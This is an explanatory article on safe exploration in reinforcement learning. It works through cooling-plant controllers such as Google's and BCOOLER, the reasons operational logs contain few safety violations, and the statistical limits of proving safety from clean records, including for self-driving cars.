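# Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning: Why Logs Hold Few Unsafe Actions and How Constrained Methods Respond

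## Trial-and-error learning on physical systems

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and observing the results. It has done best in games and simulations, where a bad move loses a few points and the program starts again. Engineers would also like to use it on physical systems such as cooling plants, cars and power grids, where trying a bad action can do harm. Safe exploration is the study of how a program can learn on such a system without damaging it or hurting people nearby.

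### The basic terms

A server hall can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Cooling units along the walls blow cold air between the racks, and every few minutes a software controller sets the fan speed and the water temperature in the units. The controller should keep electricity use low, and it must keep the air in front of the servers below a safety limit. A violation is an event in which a measured quantity, here the air temperature, exceeds its limit.

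The state is the information the controller has about the hall at one moment. In the system that Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built for a commercial data centre, described in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the state is about 80 numbers, updated every two to five minutes. They cover temperatures and humidity in the aisles, readings from each cooling unit, and the power that the servers draw. The action is what the controller sets in response. For a room with 11 cooling units, it sets 22 numbers, a fan speed and a valve opening for each unit. The valve regulates how much cold water flows, so it does roughly the same job as the water temperature in the imagined hall. The reward is a number that scores each step. In this system, it falls with the cube of the fan speed, because fan power grows that way, and it falls further as the air near the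 servers approaches and passes a temperature threshold.

A learner does not try to maximise the next reward alone. It maximises the return, the sum of all rewards to come, in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose slow fans give a reward of 1 on each of three steps while the hall warms up, then −10 on the fourth, when it overheats. Normal fans give 0.5 on every step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted total over the four steps is −4.58 for slow fans and 1.72 for normal fans. With $\gamma = 0$, only the first step counts, so the total is 1 for slow fans and 0.5 for normal fans. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead. For a controller that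 acts every five minutes, that is a little over eight hours.

A policy is the rule by which a controller chooses an action in each state. Most data centres already have one. Zhan and colleagues report that each cooling unit usually has a simple feedback controller, which operators tune by hand and run conservatively to prevent overheating. Logs are the stored records of this operation, each containing a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The behaviour policy is whatever controlled the system while the logs accumulated, whether human operators or fixed software.

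A controller that always took the action it currently rated best might never learn that slower fans would be enough. Exploration means taking actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action a small fraction of the time. If that fraction is one in twenty and the controller acts every five minutes, the hall gets about 14 random settings a day. Another method, R-max, treats untried actions as if they would turn out well. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that neither method is designed to avoid dangerous situations, and that more sophisticated strategies, which stick to one plan for a long stretch, could do more harm than random ones. A hall would probably tolerate five minutes of slow fans, but it might not tolerate three hours.

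Many learners also train a critic, which estimates the return that follows a given action in a given state. After each action, the learner shifts the critic's prediction towards the reward received plus the critic's prediction for the next step. It also shifts the policy towards actions with high estimated returns. The critic can estimate the return of any action, but no data correct its estimates for untried actions.

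### Online, offline and simulated learning

In online learning, the classic form of reinforcement learning, the latest policy runs the system, the learner uses the results to improve the policy, and the improved policy runs the next round. In the server hall, a half-trained program therefore controls the fans from the first day. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) on learning from existing data, lists this dependence on live interaction among the biggest obstacles to wider use, since collecting the data can be expensive, as with robots, or dangerous, as with cars. Many online methods reduce the live experience they need by storing and reusing old data, but they still run new policies to collect more.

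Offline learning uses a fixed set of logs, and the learner never controls the fans until training is over. It therefore has to estimate the effects of actions that the logs may not contain. Logs from a cautious controller may show fans at 80 to 100 per cent of full speed, for example, while the learner has to estimate what would have happened at 60 per cent. Levine and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a learner that only copies actions from a log in which every action is correct. Suppose it errs in 1 per cent of the states that resemble those in the log, and the task lasts 100 steps. If it can also practise, and is given the correct action for each state it reaches, the bound on its errors is about one mistake per run. If it learns from the log alone, the best available bound grows with the square of the task's length, and here it does not rule out a mistake at every step. One error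 can carry the learner into states that the log does not cover, where the 1 per cent error rate no longer applies, and it may never return to familiar states.

The third way is to let the learner explore a simulator. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes how the company did this for cooling in its own data centres. The program starts from a recorded state of a real hall and samples possible actions, and a physics-based model predicts the next state and reward for each. The pairs of state and action with the best rewards become training data for the policy. Overheating a simulated hall damages no equipment. The model needs the building's geometry, materials, equipment and control logic, and it can simulate weather that the records lack. Meta (2022) tested an earlier version on a Texas winter storm of February 2021, when the temperature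 outside fell to −2°F (−19°C). Over 15 days the model predicted the temperature of the air entering the hall with an average error of 0.5°F, using only the outside conditions, the server load and two recorded settings.

Zhan and colleagues doubt that this generalises, calling accurate simulators of server rooms costly and impractical, with large and unavoidable gaps from reality. Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the simulator has to predict. Meta's learner sets only the airflow, whereas theirs sets 22 quantities and has to account for how neighbouring units jointly affect temperatures at many points among the racks. The storm test combined extreme weather with settings that Meta had actually used, so it can't establish whether the simulator is accurate for settings nobody has used, which an exploring learner will try.

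Developers of self-driving cars rely on simulation even more. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), reinforcement learning for driving takes millions of interactions, so researchers do most of it in simulators and then have to deal with the differences between simulated and real roads. The review also describes an early experiment in which a real car learned to keep to its lane using a single camera. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) says its vehicles have traveled nearly 200 million driverless miles on public roads and its driving software has traveled billions of miles in virtual worlds.

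In practice engineers combine the routes. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, proposes starting in a simulator, moving to a small physical test rig, and then running the controller in "shadow mode" in a real data centre, where it receives live readings and computes its decisions while the existing system keeps control. The controller then gets supervised control of a non-critical part of the plant. Shadow mode carries no risk because the controller's actions never take effect, but this also means engineers cannot observe what those actions would have caused.

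### What is different about a physical system

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine obstacles to turning laboratory results into working installations. Several come from physical constraints, such as often having only one copy of the system. A standard way to speed up training is to run hundreds or thousands of copies of the environment at once, which an operator with one cooling plant cannot do.

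Collecting data from a single physical system is also slow. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) reports training for half a million steps in a simulator that advances an eighth of a second at a time. If each training step is one simulator step, that is about 17 hours of driving. The same number of steps on a cooling plant with five-minute readings would take almost five years. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention slower systems, with an hour or even several months between decisions. A cooling plant also changes during training as pumps lose efficiency and pipes clog, usually without any sensor to register it, so the early data describe a slightly different machine.

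A program that learns by trial and error on a real plant is also running the plant, so its poor actions during training affect operation. In a data center, for example, the training data come from the same system that has to keep the servers cool. Laboratory researchers, by contrast, train a program, freeze it and count only its performance in a later test. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reflects real-world conditions by scoring the policy as it learns, including its exploratory actions. Operators limit exploration to avoid poor actions, and the resulting data then cover very little of what the system could do.

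Some mistakes cannot be undone. Amodei and colleagues contrast a video game, where the program loses some score, with the real world, where a bad action may destroy the machine or trap it in a state it cannot leave. Meta gives loss of power as an example of what one miscalculation in a live data centre could cause. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) found that server-rack temperatures at Google respond slowly to a change of settings. An operator may therefore have time to undo a bad choice, but the delay between action and harm also makes it harder to learn from the mistake. A car in traffic may leave a second or less to correct one. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes the need to learn from collisions as an insurmountable barrier to real-world use and tests training without any collision penalty.

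### A safe result and a safe path to it

Safe reinforcement learning can mean that the final policy respects its limits, or that every policy used during training respects them too. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues sort existing methods by this distinction. Some methods correct the learner's actions as it trains, and in experiments these have completed training without a single violation. Others allow violations during training but produce a final policy that respects the limits.

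A learner in a simulator only needs its final policy to be safe, provided that the simulator is accurate. Offline training is safe for the plant because the program takes no actions while it trains, but the risk returns when the policy is deployed and again with each update. Over a year, this amounts to online learning with long intervals between updates. In the cycle that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe, logs from the old controller train the first policy, that policy runs the plant and produces the logs that train the second, and so on.

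Safety is harder to ensure during learning, chiefly because it has to hold when the learner knows least. A learner could find the temperature limit by overheating the hall a few times, but one that must never overheat it needs to know roughly where the limit is before it has any experience near it. Someone therefore has to give it a safe starting policy, a model of the plant, or a range of settings known to be harmless. But staying inside the known range keeps the learner from taking the measurements that would show how far the safe range extends. Risks that look acceptable for a single policy also accumulate during learning. If a learner tries 1,000 policies and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is 63 per cent.

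Evaluations of only the finished policy miss unsafe behavior during training, and some recent work measures safety in the two phases separately. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* reports the share of training episodes without a collision alongside results for the trained driver. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), in which human supervisors could take over a simulated car with a steering wheel, reports a safety cost during training that reflects collisions and other dangerous situations, separately from the later tests. Some methods aim to keep the system safe while it learns, but the problem remains open. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose one such method in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* and tried it on real robots, but they still call safe exploration "a fundamental challenge" that limits the use of reinforcement learning in the real world.

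### Two statements of the problem

Control engineers and machine-learning researchers had worked on dangerous exploration for years before 2016, when Amodei and colleagues put it on the AI safety agenda as one of five practical research problems about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that no designer intended. In safe exploration problems, the designer has specified the right objective, and the harm comes from the learning process. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

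"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a robot helicopter programmed to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Rules like this work when only a few things can go wrong and the designer knows all of them, but a program that runs a power grid can fail in too many ways to list in advance. The paper also suggests that a little prior knowledge is often enough to tell which actions are dangerous. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know very little about tigers to see that the book is safer.

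In 2019, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues considered safe exploration from the viewpoint of people who install controllers. They wrote that safety violations "will likely be very rare in logs of the system", and that in many cases the operator or product manager takes the safety limits for granted and never specifies them. Both are judgements from practice. The paper gives no count of violations in any real log, and the 2020 follow-up repeats the two sentences almost word for word, again without a count. If both judgements are right, the plant's records and written requirements, the most natural sources of prior knowledge about danger, have little to offer a learner, and a controller trained on both could still fail to identify the settings that would overheat the servers.

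## A real case: learning to run a cooling plant

Between 2016 and 2022, engineers at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind applied machine learning to cooling plants in three stages. The first system advised human operators, the second set the controls itself in Google's own data centres, and the third did the same in two buildings outside the company. Daniel Mankowitz, who co-wrote the 2019 list of obstacles to real-world reinforcement learning, also worked on the third system, and the paper about it describes how several of those obstacles arose in a working plant.

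### Google's data centres

Data-centre operators measure efficiency by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. A PUE of 1 would mean that all the electricity went to the computers. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system that used an ensemble, a group of neural networks that learn the same task separately, to predict PUE from past records of temperatures, power, pump speeds and settings. Two more ensembles predicted the data centre's temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check whether a recommendation would push the building past its operating limits. Human operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

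The engineers tested the system on one live data centre, turning the recommendations on and off. With them on, the energy used for cooling fell by 40 per cent and the PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1, fell by 15 per cent. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, put the industry's average PUE at 1.52. At a site with that average, a 15 per cent cut in the overhead would bring PUE to 1.44, whereas a 15 per cent cut in PUE itself would bring it to 1.29. Data Centre Magazine (2026) gives the result as a 15 per cent improvement in overall PUE from a system deployed across Google's global fleet, but the 2016 post describes a test at one site and plans for a wider roll-out.

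Operators told the engineers that carrying out the advice by hand took too much effort, and asked whether they could get the same savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that followed. Every five minutes it collects readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use, and picks the one with the lowest predicted use among those that satisfy the safety limits. The plant's local control system then applies those settings.

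The post lists eight safety mechanisms:

1. The system estimates its confidence in each possible action and drops the ones with low confidence.
2. It checks the chosen action against the operators' list of limits, and the local control system checks it again against its own.
3. The cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication.
4. Continuous monitoring looks for violations of the limits.
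5. If the system does violate a limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state.
6. These handovers happen smoothly, so that the settings do not jump.
7. The conventional rules remain available as a backup.
8. Operators can override the system at any time.

Seven of the eight safeguards would make just as much sense for a controller without learning. Only the confidence estimate depends on the networks' training data.

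The engineers also confined the system to a narrower operating range than the plant allowed, accepting smaller savings in exchange. Its improvement over the plant's past efficiency grew from 12 per cent at launch to around 30 per cent nine months later, while the number of training examples rose from about 12 million to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao attribute the growth to the additional data, but the comparison is with the plant's own history, so other changes over the same months could have contributed. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, was struck that the system had learned to use winter weather to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. The engineers planned to widen the operating range as the technology matured, but the post does not explain how they would decide that settings beyond it were safe.

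### Two buildings and their logs

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) report the third stage in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building controls, at two sites. The plant at one site cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the plant at the other cooled a single complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

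Each site had a chiller plant. Chilled water picks up heat from the building and returns to the chillers, which are large refrigeration machines. The chillers pass the heat to a second loop, the condenser water, and cooling towers outside release it to the air, mainly by evaporation. If the towers work harder, the condenser water gets colder and the chillers need less power, so the most efficient balance between the two shifts with the weather and the amount of heat in the building. The plants ran on a Sequence of Operations, a set of fixed rules that switches equipment on and off and sets targets such as the chilled water temperature.

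The learning controller, BCOOLER, took over choosing the targets. Every five minutes it chose 12 settings, including the temperatures of three chillers, the flow of condenser water and the number of pumps and towers in use. Its state was 50 readings that the team selected from 176. The reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes.

The team had no accurate simulator, so it started from less than a year of logs, in which the fixed rules were the behaviour policy. The rules were deterministic, so the same situation always produced the same settings, and many settings never changed. In similar conditions, for instance, the rules always set the same target for the condenser water. A model trained on such logs can predict energy use quite well from the weather and the load alone, and the early models' predictions often did not depend on the actions. These models were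 useless for choosing between actions, but their average prediction error looked good because the records used to check them contained the same repeated settings.

Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one setting at a time in a recorded situation and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. Two chillers use more energy than one when the building needs about 200 tons of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts) and less when it needs 800 tons, but the early models predicted no difference. The team wrote a few dozen tests like this one, averaged the errors into a single score and made that score the main criterion for deploying a new model.

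The team's first remedy was to remove inputs. They gave each group of predictions its own short list of inputs, built around the settings that directly affected it, so that the model had fewer ways to predict the answer without using those settings. In some cases this increased the ordinary prediction error, which the team accepted to get a model that responded to actions.

This still did not teach the model how the number of condenser water pumps affects energy use, although the pumps draw a lot of power. The team then discarded the old controller's logs and trained only on data BCOOLER produced while running the plant, even though the logs had roughly ten times as many records. Luo and colleagues suspect that the fixed rules had tied the pumps so closely to other conditions that no model could isolate the pumps' effect.

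BCOOLER's own data were more varied but accumulated slowly. One reading every five minutes gives about 300 a day, and the managers expected the new controller to match the old one within a few weeks. If the two controllers take alternate days, as they did in the later test, three weeks yield about 3,000 records for learning the effects of 12 settings. The useful data therefore had to come from trying unfamiliar settings in occupied buildings.

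### Fifty-nine limits on actions and 24 on readings

Before letting the controller do that, the team needed to know the limits, and nobody had a list. A facility manager could tell at once whether something was wrong in a given situation, but could not describe every such situation in advance, let alone express them mathematically. Through long discussions with the managers and Trane, and from its own earlier experience, the team arrived at 59 limits on actions and 24 on observations, the readings from the plant.

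A limit on an action might cap a chiller's temperature setting at 42°F, which the program can guarantee by never proposing a higher setting. A limit on an observation might require a water temperature to stay at or below 45°F. The program can only predict whether it will meet this limit, because the reading also depends on the weather and the building. Some limits were complicated, including one that capped a temperature at a value calculated from six other quantities. Some of those quantities were live measurements, and others were figures that the manager had chosen and might later change.

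Luo and colleagues kept the observation limits out of the reward and removed actions that would violate them before choosing among the rest. The managers could tolerate small violations, so a penalty for each one was the obvious choice, but Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get anyone to say how large the penalty should be.

The first version of the list was often too strict. At some time steps the limits conflicted and left the controller with no permitted action. At others they ruled out actions that the old controller took and the new one would otherwise have taken. In both cases the team went back to Trane, found the limits responsible and relaxed them. Limits that are too strict are easy to notice because the controller gets stuck or performs worse than the old one. A missing limit causes neither problem, so the team would probably learn of it only when the plant did something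 a manager objected to.

### How the controller chose an action

BCOOLER's critic was an ensemble of ten identically designed networks, each starting from different random weights and receiving the data in a different order. Given the 50 readings and a candidate set of 12 settings, each network made 25 predictions. One was the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 were the highest value that each reading with an upper limit would reach in that time, or the lowest value for each reading with a lower limit. The networks learned from what had followed each recorded action, whereas many critics also build on their own later predictions. The team chose this approach partly because managers found a fixed window easier to understand than a discount factor. They retrained the critic every day.

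Every five minutes the controller went through four steps, and it had about a minute to finish them.

1. It generated candidate actions. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, there are about 10 million combinations. The program built them up one setting at a time and dropped those that broke a limit on actions, which left around 100,000. Most of them lay close to the current settings, with a few further away.
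2. It ran every candidate through the ten networks and calculated the mean and the standard deviation of their predictions. The standard deviation measures how far the networks disagree, and so roughly how unfamiliar the action is.
3. It discarded every candidate $a$ that might break a limit on an observation. For a ceiling $u$, a candidate survived only if

$$\mu_c(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(a) \le u,$$

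   where $\mu_c$ is the mean prediction for the limited reading, $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation and $\alpha$ sets the width of the safety margin. The team used $\alpha = 1$.
4. It chose one of the survivors. In 95 per cent of cases it exploited, taking the action with the lowest value of predicted energy plus one standard deviation. In the other 5 per cent it explored, drawing an action at random with better odds for those with a low value of predicted energy minus one standard deviation.

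Suppose the ceiling is 45°F and two candidates both have a mean prediction of 44.5°F. If the networks disagree by 0.3°F about the first and 0.8°F about the second, the controller treats the first as 44.8°F and keeps it, but treats the second as 45.3°F and rejects it. Now suppose two remaining candidates have predicted power use of 500 ± 10 and 495 ± 30 kilowatts. When exploiting, the controller adds the uncertainty, gets 510 and 525, and picks the first. When exploring, it subtracts the uncertainty, gets 490 and 465, and is more likely to pick the second.

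When the controller explores, it therefore favours actions whose energy savings the networks disagree about, but disagreement about safety always counts against an action. BCOOLER explored as often as the imagined server hall's epsilon-greedy controller, but its exploratory choices had all passed the safety filter and looked as though they could save energy. The filter can also keep the controller from ever trying an action whose safety the networks disagree about.

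Luo and colleagues guarantee that the controller respects the limits on observations if its predictions are correct. Disagreement among the ten networks is an imperfect warning of wrong predictions, because all ten learn from the same records and can share a mistake. If they all ignored a setting, as the early models did, they would agree as much about an untried value of it as about a familiar one. The tests for ignored actions were therefore also a safety measure, although the team introduced them to improve performance.

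Some decisions required planning more than 15 minutes ahead. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so turning one off required confidence that the others could cope for that long. Instead of using the critic for this decision, the team wrote rules based on engineers' knowledge and past data. The controller also did not set the order in which the chillers took turns, which can change only every few weeks.

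The old rules stayed as the fallback controller. The building accepted BCOOLER's recommendations only after an operator flipped a switch, and the building's own software could change an action before it reached the equipment, a simple kind of safety layer. Control returned to the rules automatically if BCOOLER exceeded a limit by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. The team or Trane, the controls company, could also switch BCOOLER off by hand, after which only Trane could switch it back on.

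### The alternating-day test

Weather and the number of people in a building affect its cooling plant's energy use, which makes it hard to compare two controllers on the same plant. At each site, BCOOLER and the old rules alternated daily for three months. The team discarded the first two hours of data after each switch so that lingering effects of one controller would not affect the other's results. It then grouped the remaining hours by outside temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time the plant had spent in each group.

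BCOOLER used 9 per cent less energy than the old rules at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. The rules had just been tuned as part of preparing the buildings, so the gain over an ordinary plant might be larger. The savings were greatest in cool weather and at low load. On hot, busy days the equipment ran close to capacity, so the controller had little to decide.

Part of the gain came from the condenser water temperature, which the old rules had held constant in similar conditions. BCOOLER usually set it lower, so the towers used more energy and the chillers used less, and total energy use fell. It also learned to correct for faulty sensors. In one example, the supply water was limited to 45°F, and a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main sensor's reading to the 45°F limit. Luo and colleagues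 present this as an improvement, and it was one as long as the main sensor was right. But the limit applied to that sensor's reading, so if the main sensor had read too low, the same behaviour would have let the water get warmer than the manager intended.

The paper reports that BCOOLER satisfied the limits on observations "most of the time at a comparable rate" to the old rules, measured limit by limit at one of the sites. Some violations came from limits so tight that the old controller broke them too, and the team loosened these with Trane. The result is hard to interpret as a safety record because breaking an overly tight limit may have harmed nobody, and the rate doesn't show how far either controller went past a limit. It is still somewhat reassuring that a controller that deliberately tried uncertain actions in occupied buildings for three months did not do noticeably worse on the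 stated limits than the rules it replaced.

### Doubts about the savings

The experiment cannot show which parts of the design produced the savings. Researchers usually test this with an ablation, in which they remove one component and run the system again. Here each version would have needed weeks on the same plant, while the weather changed, chillers lost efficiency and technicians recalibrated sensors. Luo and colleagues judged this infeasible and reported no ablations. The savings grew during the trial, but the researchers could not separate three possible explanations: a better model from more data, software fixes, and autumn weather that left more room for improvement. The evidence that the safety margin or the switch to BCOOLER's own data helped is therefore mostly engineering judgement, supported by the tests on the model.

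The energy figure also covers only the chiller plant. If the controller sends out slightly warmer water, fans elsewhere in the building may need to move more air to deliver the same cooling, and the total leaves out their electricity. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, analyse a related error in field trials that control a few rooms and report savings for those rooms alone. In their simulated example, a new controller heats a quarter of a building during a cold spell and appears to save $1.83, or 18 per cent. But heat leaks into that cooler quarter from the rest of the building, raising heating costs there by $1.21, so the true saving is 62 cents, about 1.5 per cent of the whole bill. Of 80 published demonstrations in commercial buildings, only 34 controlled the whole building, and none of the other 46 explicitly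 allowed for this leakage when reporting savings. Luo and colleagues avoid the leakage error because each plant served whole buildings.

Sources disagree on whether Google's own system used reinforcement learning. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, accepts the two buildings as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but notes that they are "two live field experiments rather than a broad durable rollout". He does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed case unless a public first-hand source shows that they used reinforcement learning and not predictive control, which forecasts the results of possible actions and picks the best. The 2018 post never uses the term "reinforcement learning", and its description fits predictive control well. But Luo and colleagues call their algorithm, BCOOLER, "similar to" Google's, and on any single day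 it also forecasts results and picks the best action. They regard it as reinforcement learning because it improves its policy by learning every day from the results of its own actions. The 2018 system also improved as its data accumulated, so the two probably deserve the same label. They differ more clearly on exploration. BCOOLER deliberately chose some actions because they were uncertain, whereas the 2018 post mentions uncertainty only as a reason to reject an action.

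Savings reported at one site also don't reliably predict savings at another. *AI cooling optimization* (2026), from the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, warns that the double-digit figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what operators can save at their own facilities. It says the best-known benchmark is still Google's 40 per cent from 2016. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, used abstracts to sort 28 studies of control methods by how the methods were tested. Eighteen studies used only simulations, and five tested on physical hardware or at a production site. The paper also cites a review in which savings range from 2 to 89 per cent for machine learning and from 5 to 90 per cent for simpler heuristics, so neither can be ranked above the other.

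### What is running in 2026

Phaidra (2026), which sells learning controllers for cooling, announced in March that it had tested a reinforcement learning agent on live, liquid-cooled clusters of AI chips. Conventional controllers respond only once the coolant warms up, which can take three to five minutes after the chips start a heavy job. Phaidra's agent monitors the electrical power going into the racks and adjusts the cooling in under ten seconds. The company says this cut temperature overshoots by 75 to 80 per cent compared with well-tuned conventional controllers, and that it is now extending the agent across the liquid-cooled data centres of the cloud company CoreWeave. These are the vendor's own figures, and they measure temperature control, not energy saved. Zhan and colleagues have also produced controllers for real data centres using offline learning, and Meta has done so using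 a simulator. Google's system was running in multiple data centres in 2018, but the highlights of its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) do not mention AI control of cooling, so its current use is less clear.

Suppliers have adopted AI faster than their customers. In a survey of vendors by Uptime Institute (2026), 37 per cent already offered AI features in their products, with cooling among the most common uses, and three in four reported that at least some customers were hesitant because of concerns about data quality. Donnellan and colleagues asked data-centre operators which decisions they would leave to an AI system adequately trained on historical data. Only 31 per cent would let it choose settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed ranges, down from 35 per cent a year earlier, and 16 per cent would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment. Few operators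 have experience with such systems, and those who do seldom publish their results because they fear losing a competitive advantage.

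## Why logs of past operation contain few unsafe actions

The old control rules at BCOOLER's two sites hardly varied their settings, so the early models learned little from the logs about the effects of actions. Logs of this kind also contain very few violations. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues judged this from practice, and the way plants run gives several reasons to believe it. Each of these causes misleads a learner in a different way.

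### How violations stay out of the record

Operators try to prevent violations and mostly succeed. Zhan and colleagues left the ordinary controllers running in one server room for two weeks in July 2024. The two cold aisles they tracked, from which the servers draw their air, stayed below the 25°C limit throughout. When a setting causes trouble, somebody usually changes it, so the few violations in an old log tend to come from settings the plant no longer uses.

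Fixed controllers also produce repetitive data. In a two-day sample from the same room, several cooling units ran their fans at an almost constant speed for long stretches. The room's history came to about 140,000 records over 15 months, but a thousand records of one fan speed in similar conditions provide little more information than one experiment. If the fans never ran at 60 per cent, a count of violations by fan speed would show zero for that setting, just as it would for a setting with months of safe use.

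Alarms and fallback controllers cut dangerous episodes short. Suppose the imagined server hall has a limit of 27°C and a fallback controller that runs the fans at full speed once the air reaches 26°C. One afternoon the operators try slow fans, the temperature climbs to 26°C in half an hour, and the fallback brings it down again. The log shows low energy use, a highest reading of 26.1°C and no violation, although the hall would have passed 27°C a few minutes later without the fallback. Statisticians call such data censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event could occur.

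When a fallback controller steps in before slow fans let the temperature pass 27°C, the log records no violation. A learner that counts only readings above 27°C will therefore assign no penalty to running the fans slowly, and a policy trained on such logs may end up needing the fallback controller several times a day. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues accept that a plant may have a fallback controller, but say that a learner should not explicitly rely on it.

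Test drives of self-driving cars have the same gap. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, describes trained drivers who take over when a failure seems imminent. Developers then work out what the car would have done and whether it would have crashed, which depends on a model of how everyone else on the road would have reacted. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) puts the rate of takeovers in California at about one per 50,000 miles, while human drivers travel around 100 million miles for each death. At those rates, a fleet would log some 2,000 takeovers in the distance over which human drivers cause one death. Most would presumably have ended harmlessly, but the log does not show which.

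Operators also choose risky actions for reasons that affect the outcome. Suppose they ran the fans slowly 500 times, always on winter nights with the servers half idle, and nothing overheated. They ran the fans at full speed 200 times, mostly when the hall was already too warm, and the hall passed its limit 10 times. The violation rate is zero for slow fans and 5 per cent for fast fans. A learner that compares only these rates will rank slow fans as safer.

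Statisticians call this confounding. The usual remedy is to compare the two settings under the same weather and load, but that is impossible here because nobody ran slow fans on a hot, busy day. This remedy also fails if the operators acted on information the sensors do not record, such as a phone call about a large computing job that was about to end.

### What a clean year can establish

A year of five-minute records has 365 × 288 = 105,120 steps. Suppose none of them contains a violation, and let $p$ be the unknown chance of a violation at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of a clean year is $(1-p)^{105{,}120}$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

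$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{105{,}120} \approx 0.0000285$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. At this rate, the controller would overheat the hall about three times a year on average, so a year with no violations could be luck. If the true rate is one violation a year, 37 per cent of years will have none.

More frequent readings do not help much. With one reading a minute, the log has 525,600 steps and the bound per step falls to a fifth, but the bound for the year is still three violations. Successive readings are also far from independent, since a hall that is cool now will almost certainly be cool in a minute. The strength of the evidence depends on how long the plant has run and how many different conditions it has met. Ten years without a violation would lower the bound to 0.3 violations a year, if the plant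 had not changed in that time.

The bound applies only to the behaviour policy. If the old controller used 60 per cent fan speed on just 100 steps, all without a violation, then $n$ is 100 for that setting and the upper bound is about 3 per cent a step. A new policy that ran the fans at 60 per cent all year could therefore be in violation on some 3,100 steps, which would still be consistent with the log. For a setting the old controller never used, $n$ is zero and there is no bound. The 3 per cent bound also holds only if the new policy meets the same conditions as those 100 steps, which is unlikely if they all fell on winter nights.

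### The same calculation for cars

Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to driving. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, developers would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common, so the same test for injuries would take just under 4 million miles without one.

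Real cars will not have a perfect record, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20 per cent. That takes about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take the same 100 cars roughly 400 years. A safer fleet would take even longer because its deaths would be rarer.

Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode over six years. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same cities, excluding freeways.

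| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Fewer crashes than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 55 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 841 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 357 |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. The company's figures imply about 58 serious-injury crashes at the human rate, compared with the three that occurred. The company made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports filed with the federal regulator, which other researchers can download.

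Waymo says, however, that it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock's test requires. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance at the national rate. That rate includes freeways and motorcycles, so it is a poor match for a robotaxi on city streets.

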